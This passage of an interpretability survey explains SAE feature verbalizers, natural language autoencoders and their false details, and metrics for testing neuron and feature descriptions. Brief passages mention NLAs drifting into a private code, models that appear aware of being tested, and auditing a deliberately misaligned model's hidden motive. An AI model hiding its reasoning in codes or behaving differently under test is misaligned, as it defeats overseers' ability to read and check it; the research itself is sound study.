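The first row shows that just adding the vector to a prompt hardly works for these features. A fairly small amount of training improves the results a lot. Smaller models did much worse. With 12,000 descriptions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 32.9% agreement on the first test and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 19.6%, at similar relative depths. Agreement also tended to be lower for features from later layers, perhaps because fewer layers remain to process the vector.

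The verbalizer also worked on a different SAE trained on the same layer, with agreement between 56.5% and 65.9%, so it must have learned something about directions in that layer, not just one SAE's list of features. Two further experiments support this. Adding the directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" produced "love of coffee". Reversing a direction described as "lessons learned" produced "lesson plan", which is related but not an opposite.

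A description can match Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because the verbalizer learned to predict what an explainer would write after reading a feature's top examples and may have picked up the explainer's habits, including its errors. Sometimes the verbalizer's description was better than Neuronpedia's. For one feature, Neuronpedia had "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the verbalizer wrote "forever", the word on which the strongest activation always fell. Meng and colleagues selected such cases by hand, so we don't know how common they are.

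The test features also all had a coherent pattern. A verbalizer trained only on such features has not been trained to report that a feature lacks one. The vector it receives is the SAE's writing direction, while a separate reading direction and a constant determine when the feature fires. The two directions are often related, but a description based on one is at best an informed guess about the other.

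### How natural language autoencoders work

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) judge a description of an activation by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) therefore doesn't need correct descriptions. Chalnev independently developed a similar method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, based on the idea that translating a good translation back should recover the original.

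An NLA has two parts, both adapted from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one token's input vector, and it writes an explanation z of four or five short passages. The reconstructor receives only the explanation. It is cut off at the layer that h came from, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h. The two parts are trained to minimize the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

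L = average of |h − AR(z)|²

AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. The activations are rescaled to length 1, so the error depends only on direction. If the estimate also has length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2.

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

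FVE = 1 − L / (error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation from a middle layer, because it has never received one as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use supervised training as a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. For a Korean history text that stops at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude notes that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed. The verbalizer learns to produce these answers from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

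**Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer then writes several explanations of each activation, and the reward for each explanation is minus its reconstruction error. If three explanations have errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 0.4, so training makes the second explanation more likely and the first less likely. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the verbalizer's output is a sequence of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. The reconstructor outputs a vector, so ordinary gradient descent can train it on the same explanations.

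**KL penalty.** Nothing in the loss requires the explanations to be readable. The two parts could develop a private code, and in early experiments without a warm start some runs did turn into garbled text while the FVE rose. To discourage this, training also penalizes the verbalizer for moving away from the way it wrote after the warm start:

objective = reward − β · KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from those it gave after the warm start, and β sets the size of the penalty. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5, that token alone adds 0.5 × ln(500), or about 3.1, to the divergence. The penalty is therefore much smaller for ordinary English than for a code.

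The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using their meaning rather than a code hidden in their wording. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

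### Useful explanations with false details

NLA explanations often contain plainly false statements about the text. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of the line mentions a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model has already chosen its rhyme. It also quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the text.

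Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, for example, the explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data with translated questions but untranslated answers.

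In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness and truth of explanations separately. To measure usefulness, they gave a language model only the explanation and asked it to choose the text's real continuation from ten candidates. To measure truth, they had a model split each explanation into single claims and check each claim against the text. The table gives the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released.

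| Target model | Right continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One text in the study gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicates that the text is giving someone's real name, but the names it contains are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could easily use this explanation to pick out the right continuation and still get every name wrong.

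The error rates somewhat overstate the problem because a claim counts as unsupported if the text up to that token doesn't establish it, and some of these claims may be correct about what the model will write. But invented names and quotations are errors by any standard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

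### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect false explanations because the training objective doesn't require explanations to be true. If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text contains enough information to identify that activation, but what it says about the activation may still be false. Similarly, a witness may describe a suspect's clothes well enough for the police to find the person but be wrong about what the person did.

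Their main example is an explanation with two clauses. The first identifies the state by when it occurs (with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately"), and the second characterizes it by what it does (the model is deciding to soften bad news). If the reconstructor can rebuild the vector from the first clause alone, deleting the second doesn't lower the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words change the reconstructed vector, so a false clause can still lead to an accurate reconstruction.

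Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offered some evidence that the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones. Removing a true claim from an explanation raised the error more than removing a false one, although the results were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. This pattern would be expected if the reconstructor relies on closeness to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

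An experiment by other researchers supports Šekrst and Geld more directly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gave an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B a warm start on entirely implausible statements. After reinforcement learning, 99.3% of the NLA's statements were still implausible, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as NLAs with a normal warm start. A high FVE therefore can't show that an explanation is true. Normal explanations must be plausible largely because of the warm start, and so because of Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

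The same problem affects claims about whether models know they are being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state differs between tests and real use. But a state that represents artificial-sounding prompts, or the usual format of a test, would change in the same way. The cases examined so far therefore fit more than one description, as with Carnap's horse and unicorn.

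### Editing an explanation to change the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations by changing them. In the explanation for the couplet, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They then added this difference to the model's activation at the end of the first line, rescaled to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length:

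h → h + α|h| · Δ/|Δ|

The second line ended with "a starving rabbit" before the edit, and one edited version ended with "a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. When α was at least 0.5, "rabbit" no longer appeared, but some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This result shows that the reconstructor can translate words into vectors that affect the model as those words would suggest. It is weaker evidence that the original explanation was true, because adding a "mouse" direction might well make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had been planning to write "rabbit". The best evidence for that plan comes from earlier work on Claude Haiku 3.5 that used other methods. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where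 the earlier work had found the plan.

A second experiment avoided putting the desired answer in the edited text. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalized. Adding the resulting difference vector made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The researchers concluded that the explanation had captured a belief that influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld think the model may have responded to the difference vector as it would to a written instruction. On that reading, the state affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the task or a tendency towards certain answers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public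 interface.

The strength of such edits also matters. *VERS* (2026) uses edited explanations to change how often a reasoning model expresses doubt about its work. Its tests use a small strength of 0.25 because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt. An experiment with large α therefore can't show that the edit's meaning caused the result unless it includes control edits of the same size.

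Šekrst and Geld propose using this technique to check explanations clause by clause. If deleting or altering a clause does not change the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that clause. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the clause implies. Šekrst and Geld regard the behaviour as the real test because it doesn't depend on the reconstructor's score.

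### Does the verbalizer only reconstruct nearby text?

The criticism about text inversion also applies to NLAs. Their explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, and a perfect copy of the input would allow a good reconstruction of the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by limiting explanations to fewer than 500 tokens and using inputs longer than that, but a paraphrase of the last few sentences would easily fit.

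Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with models that had been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each of four base models had three versions, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". All three versions received the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalizers had been trained only on the base models. At the tokens the versions had in common, explanations included the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have produced all three words equally often.

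Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used vectors that no text had produced. They did arithmetic on the activations for single words, as in the well-known example

king − man + woman ≈ queen

and gave the results to the four released verbalizers. Depending on the model, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the word that completed the analogy. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The answer might have come from an added word alone, as "woman" might suggest "queen". The researchers therefore also looked only at analogies where explanations of the word in the position of "woman" never mentioned the target. The target still appeared in 77% to 82% of explanations of the combined vector.

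These two experiments rule out the strongest form of the objection, that verbalizers ignore everything in the vector except the nearby text. They don't show that a typical explanation contains information from outside the text, because researchers chose both cases so that the answer could not come from the text.

An explanation may also contain knowledge from the verbalizer's own weights. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated investigator had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to its training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in fewer than 3% with other tools. But the NLA began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held information about the motive. This makes it harder to tell whether the information came from the activation, though the tool is no less useful to an investigator. The experiment with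 secret words doesn't have this problem, because the verbalizers had never learned those secrets.

### What better reconstruction rewards

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked whether NLAs become more useful for investigating models as training continues. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to judge when a piece of prose was written, how old a blogger was or what an essay writer's native language was. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with NLA explanations of four to eight activations than with the text itself. The explanations apparently revealed information that the model represents but does not use when asked directly, although the verbalizer may have inferred some of it.

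All the scores rose in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, some kept rising, but the scores for estimating when prose was written and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to an investigator may be replaced by information more useful to the reconstructor.

Another of their tests measured whether explanations reveal the cause of a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong answer, and a judge used the explanation to decide whether the mark had caused the mistake. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the scores. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had also tested whether interpretability tools help predict how a change in the prompt will change a model's behaviour. NLAs and two other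 tools did not improve on predictions made from the transcript alone. When a change did alter the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In practice, the explanations therefore contain few of the causal claims that worry Šekrst and Geld. More often, a reader sees a concept mentioned near a behaviour and assumes that one caused the other.

Lek and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the loss itself. When several activations fit an explanation, the reconstructor can do no better than point towards their average, μ, which gives an expected error of

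2 − 2|μ|

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average is zero, so the error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of left and right is also zero, so the error is still 2 and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for this true and useful information.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose "right", and the verbalizer earns a reward. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness, with a smaller rise in false claims and fewer faults in the writing. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't reward truth directly.

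Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly for the last 50 rounds of training. A language model acted as judge, checking the claims in each explanation against the text, adding to the reward for true claims and subtracting for false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, but the explanations became somewhat less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations. When the same reward was applied throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. The judge could check only claims about the text, so claims about the internal processing of the model being explained went unchecked.

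### From descriptions of states to conditions

Even a completely accurate NLA would describe one state at a time. Suppose a feature is active at the end of a question about Dallas, and the NLA's explanation of the state there mentions Texas. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that also occurs with Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. Deciding between these requires other inputs, such as questions about Atlanta or a small town in Texas. The explanation for the Dallas question doesn't cover those inputs, and it doesn't refer to the feature's vector w or threshold η.

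Someone could run an NLA on many texts, note where a feature fires, and look for what the explanations at those tokens have in common. This might reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the texts themselves, such as a plan or a secret word. But they would still have to infer a condition from a set of examples, and the examples would now be explanations that may be inaccurate. This also takes a lot of compute. The released verbalizers write about 130 tokens for each activation, so the 4.7 million explanations that Torrielli and colleagues collected came to about 600 million tokens.

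A vector can also be turned into new examples. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trains a model to write text whose activation points in a given direction. The model was trained only on English, but in 12 of 21 unfamiliar languages and subject areas, its text matched the target activation better than the best match found by searching ten million tokens from the same language or subject area. This could help with features that rarely fire on existing text. The generated text is still only an example, so someone has to work out which of its properties made the feature fire.

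## Testing whether a description is correct

A description can be too broad, covering inputs on which the feature doesn't fire, or too narrow, missing inputs on which it does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates both errors with a neuron that fires on pets. In the test images, the neuron fires on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

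| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the feature. Recall is the share of inputs activating the feature that fit the description. For a feature that fires on both dogs and cats, "animal" is too broad and lowers precision, while "dog" or "cat" alone is too narrow and lowers recall. Intersection over union (IoU) falls in both cases.

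A common check is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, so an overly broad description such as "animal" would pass.

### Predicting activations from a description

Automated tests often ask a scorer model to predict from the description what the feature does on some text. In simulation, the test OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real activations a:

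r = average of (p − mean of p)(a − mean of a) / (σₚσₐ)

Here σₚ and σₐ are the standard deviations of p and a. The score is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and about 0 if they are unrelated. Predicting every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually simulate only a few passages, some that activate the feature most and some chosen at random.

In detection, the scorer predicts only whether a whole passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this costs $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the scorer, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Detection is also a less strict test, because a description can score well if it identifies the right kind of passage but not the right word.

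Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and a scorer uses the description to judge whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A description can pass this test by naming the right word without the right context. Suppose a feature fires on "the" only in legal documents, and the description is "the word 'the'". The scorer will easily recognise correct marks in fuzzing, but in detection it will wrongly match the description to almost every random passage.

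These three tests are better at catching descriptions that are too narrow than ones that are too broad. A description that is too narrow loses points because it doesn't fit some of the passages that activate the feature. One that is too broad loses points only if some of the other passages happen to fit it, which is unlikely when it describes a rare word or topic.

### Writing new text and steering the model

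Another approach is to have a language model write new passages that fit the description, then measure how the feature responds. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, compare these activations with those on random passages of real text. If P is the probability that a written passage activates the feature more than a random one does, then

clarity = |2P − 1|

Clarity is 0 if written passages do no better than random ones (P = 0.5) and 1 if they always activate the feature more.

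One feature in Puri and colleagues' paper fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". A language model given this description writes about ordinary belts, which hardly activate the feature, so clarity is low. Two other scores, both based on real text, are high. Responsiveness measures whether passages that express the concept activate the feature more than passages that don't, and purity measures whether the strongest activations occur only on the concept. The researchers choose the real passages by how strongly they activate the feature, so most uses of "belt" in them are probably part of the expression.

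Clarity does not penalize descriptions that are too narrow. "Dog" would get a perfect score as a description of the pet neuron, since pictures of dogs activate it. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests based only on generated inputs favour overly specific descriptions.

Steering tests whether changing the feature changes what the model writes. Puri and colleagues multiply the feature's activation by various factors while the model continues random passages, and a language model judges how many continuations express the concept. They call the resulting score faithfulness:

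faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and R is the highest share at any factor. The score is 0 if no factor raises the share. If the share rises from 10% to 40%, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

A description can score high on a steering test without correctly stating when the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores even tended to do slightly better on the group's own steering test.

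Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses the feature in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) discusses an edit along a direction with two components. One tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output, and the other affects the output but is normally inactive. The edit passes information from the first to the second, so it changes the model's answer by a route the unedited model doesn't use. Conversely, switching off a feature the model uses may have no effect if another part of the network carries the same information.

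| Test | Penalizes broad descriptions | Penalizes narrow descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | weakly | yes, for the activations sampled |
| Detection and fuzzing | weakly | yes, for the activations sampled |
| Clarity | yes | no |
| Steering | not directly | not directly |

A description that is too narrow can still pass the first two tests if the sample is too limited. Puri and colleagues selected the 10% of neuron descriptions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the highest simulation scores. These had slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the full set but worse purity, meaning the neurons often fired strongly on things their descriptions didn't mention.

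### The base-rate problem

Suppose a feature fires on 1% of tokens. A description correctly matches 90% of these and wrongly matches 5% of the rest. In 10,000 tokens, this gives:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description matches | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Description does not match | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on tokens where the feature fires and tokens where it doesn't. Here it is 92.5%, the average of 90% and 95%, even though the description is a poor predictor of where the feature fires. The feature fires on only 90 of the 585 tokens that match the description, so precision is about 15%. The IoU is also low, at 90/595, or 0.15.

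Ordinary accuracy is no better as a measure. It is 95% here, but a description that matched nothing at all would score 99%. (Overall fidelity can flatter extracted rules for a similar reason.)

A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples overstates a description's precision when the feature is rarely active. Suppose a description matches 90% of activating passages and 5% of non-activating ones. With 100 of each, it would make 90 correct matches and 5 wrong ones, for a precision of 95%. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages in their comparisons, but they estimate that an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. At that rate, fewer than one in 500 of the description's matches would be right.

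Oikarinen and colleagues tested which scores can detect such errors. They took the correct labels for a concept and either removed half of them at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added as many again at random, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. Of the 18 scores they tested, only five passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- IoU
- the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
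- the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision at every level of recall.

Balanced accuracy and AUC failed to penalize added labels, mainly when the feature was rare. Suppose a description perfectly matches a feature that fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens. Adding 100 wrong matches halves precision, but balanced accuracy only drops from 100% to 99.5%, because the wrong matches are a small share of the 9,900 tokens on which the feature doesn't fire.

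The choice of inputs can also make a good score unreliable. Correlation passed both tests on an ordinary sample but failed when half the inputs came from the feature's strongest activations, as is common in simulation. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each score separated right from wrong descriptions of neurons with known functions. Correlation averaged 0.88 out of 1 with ordinary sampling, the highest of any score, but only 0.66 with half-and-half sampling.

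### Neuron descriptions tested in both directions

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 of the descriptions GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL for both kinds of error. All had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them among the best in the study.

To find descriptions that were too broad, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them in sentences. To find descriptions that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand.

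GPT-4's descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so GPT-4's descriptions contained real information. But on average, a neuron didn't fire on about a third of the examples that fit its description, and half of the text that activated it didn't fit the description. One neuron described as responding to days of the week fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. Another, described as responding to colour words, fired on violet and pink but not magenta.

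Some of the shortfall in recall may arise because the test counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI had designed its descriptions mainly to explain strong activations. This doesn't explain the precision errors, since a neuron that stays at zero on "Thursday" does not respond to days of the week in general.

The paper also explains how such descriptions can get high simulation scores. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The strongest ones all contain "2000", so the error shows only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of this is

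1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The description will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although its precision would be 0.5 on a test with equal numbers of the two years.

The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way the descriptions suggest. When GPT-2 XL reads "The year after 2023 is", it should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the value it has when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001.

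They found no task in which changing a single neuron had such an effect, so they changed many at once, choosing those with the highest-scoring descriptions for a concept, such as numbers, verbs or places. On most tasks, this had about as much effect as changing the same number of random neurons, although for numbers the described neurons had a somewhat greater effect. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a far greater effect. In the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for about 80% of the effect of changing every neuron.

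A single neuron's failure is weak evidence against its description, because a network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons. The comparison between groups of the same size is stronger evidence, because some neurons had a large effect and the descriptions did little to identify them.

Some descriptions were too vague to test properly. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain the vague phrase "related to". The paper suggests using a formal language instead, as Boggust and colleagues later did with semantic regexes.

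### Testing image descriptions with generated pictures

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) applies the generation test to neurons in image networks. A text-to-image model generates images from the description, and the method compares the neuron's activations on these images and on ordinary photographs. The main score is the AUC, which measures how well the activations separate the two sets.

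Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on output neurons, whose correct labels are known. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in each of four networks, while random labels scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The researchers then compared three methods on neurons near the end of six networks, using 50 neurons from each:

| Method | Lowest average AUC | Highest average AUC |
|---|---|---|
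| MILAN | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| INVERT | 0.73 | 0.96 |

CLIP-Dissect chooses from a long list of words. It compares them with the images that activate the neuron, using a model that measures how well a text fits a picture. A fourth method, FALCON, scored close to chance in the one network where Kopf and colleagues tested it. In that network, all four methods generally scored lower for earlier layers.

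MILAN's phrases agreed fairly well with human descriptions, but the annotators, like MILAN, saw only the images that activated each neuron most.

The comparison may also be unfair to MILAN. Its phrases include "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw, so a low score doesn't always mean that a phrase is false. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. Generated images also don't show what a description leaves out, so a label that covers only one of a neuron's concepts can score well. The results are therefore better evidence that MILAN's phrases often fail to pick out images that activate the neuron than that the other two methods give complete descriptions.

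### Scores for random networks

A score that measures whether researchers have found something a network learned should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights, had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing and detection.

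In many settings the trained and random versions had similar scores, and for the largest model their fuzzing scores overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models. In a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores for this version were close to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they represent the same token in much the same way each time, so an SAE can find features that fire on particular words. A description such as "the word 'river'" may then be correct. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models they still responded to only one or a few.

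Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not show that an SAE has found features the network learned or computations it performs. They recommend using random networks as a routine baseline, but they do not conclude that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks. The individual descriptions may still be correct, but their result shows that a description can be right about when a feature fires without telling us anything about what the network learned.

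Scores for individual features are also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions repeatedly while changing the body of text, the random sample of passages, the explainer or the wording. It measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, where 1 is perfect. With a new random sample from the same text, reliability was about zero for simulation, and 0.18 and 0.07 for detection in the two language models tested. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample were hardly more likely than other features to be in the top ten in another.

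Average scores were much steadier than scores for single features. Across four bodies of text, the average detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69. A steady average can therefore hide large changes in individual scores, which matters to someone checking whether a particular description is right.

Detection was the most stable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of a description changed. Yet in Paulo and colleagues' study, fuzzing scores correlated best with human ratings (rank correlation 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection). These results are compatible because scores can correlate with human ratings across a varied set of features and still change when someone rephrases a description.

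### Where in the process descriptions fail

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a pattern or that the feature has no pattern to find. In *DECODE*, three interpretability experts each sorted about 90 to 110 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B by the source of the problem, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. For each feature, the experts saw examples from the whole activation range, descriptions from three explainers and three scores for each description.

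| Diagnosis | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Well explained | 45% to 51% |
| Noisy activation: no coherent pattern in the examples | 43% to 46% |
| Explainer missed a pattern in wording or context | 5% to 9% |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | less than 0.5% |

Most failures therefore seem to come from the SAE. Better prompts for the explainer would not fix these features, but a better SAE might.

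Testing features one at a time cannot reveal the rarest failure, an arbitrary boundary between two features. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different feature. Separate descriptions of the two features could be accurate, and an expert could see the arbitrary boundary only by comparing them.

Scores alone were often not enough to identify noisy features. The researchers compared each diagnosis with a reference set of 233 features that one of them had labelled with help from a language model. Rules that applied fixed cut-offs, mostly to the scores, classified 58% of the noisy features as having good explanations and only 10% as noisy. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features in their sessions.

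The exact shares are uncertain because the classifier's labels were much less accurate than the experts' hand-assigned labels. On a measure that weights each category equally and has a maximum of 1, the hand-assigned labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts gave only 0.62. But excluding split concepts, noisy activation was also the most common failure among the features sorted by hand, with 61 of 81 diagnoses.

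The SAE may not be the problem for all of these features. The experts saw 20 examples of each, so "noisy" means they found no pattern in those examples. The paper acknowledges that features with several unrelated meanings, or features best described by their effect on the output, may need a category of their own.

### Choosing inputs that separate rival conditions

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a description. The support is weak if the description is based only on selected activating examples, and moderate if it makes correct predictions on new activating and non-activating examples. The strongest support comes from counterexamples and near misses that distinguish the description from similar ones.

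Testing a description on new examples is not enough, because rival conditions usually agree about them. For example, 32 is both even and a power of two, so it can't distinguish between those conditions. A better test uses examples on which the conditions disagree. The table illustrates this for the feature described as "belt", with the predictions of three possible descriptions for three invented sentences.

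| Sentence | "belt" | "under someone's belt" | "having experience" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has ten years of teaching under her belt. | fires | fires | fires |
| He buckled his leather belt. | fires | does not fire | does not fire |
| She has taught for ten years. | does not fire | does not fire | fires |

The first sentence most resembles the feature's known examples, but it is the least useful test because all three descriptions lead to the same prediction. The second tests whether "belt" is too broad. The third tests whether "under someone's belt" is too narrow, which text written to fit that description could not show. If the feature fires only on the first sentence, "under someone's belt" is the only description that fits the results.

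Random sampling rarely supplies such sentences. If two descriptions disagree about one passage in a thousand, the chance that 100 random passages include at least one that separates them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

When several conditions fit the original sample, writing a sentence that satisfies one but not another ensures that they can be compared. Carnap's linguist did this by asking Karl about a unicorn, to learn whether his word "Pferd" meant "horse" or "horse or unicorn". This comparison matters more than a high average score because a claimed condition is supposed to hold for new inputs, and the original sample cannot show which of the conditions does.

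Chosen inputs, too, can rule out only the rival descriptions someone has thought of, so researchers also need to look at real text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the description. Chosen inputs also don't show how often a description is right in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a random sample and a score that accounts for how rarely the feature fires. A feature may respond erratically to strange inputs, so it is best to change as little as possible in a natural sentence and try several versions. One expert in the *DECODE* study asked for a way to type in new text for such tests, because the fixed examples were not enough to determine what a feature responded to.

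## When no short condition fits

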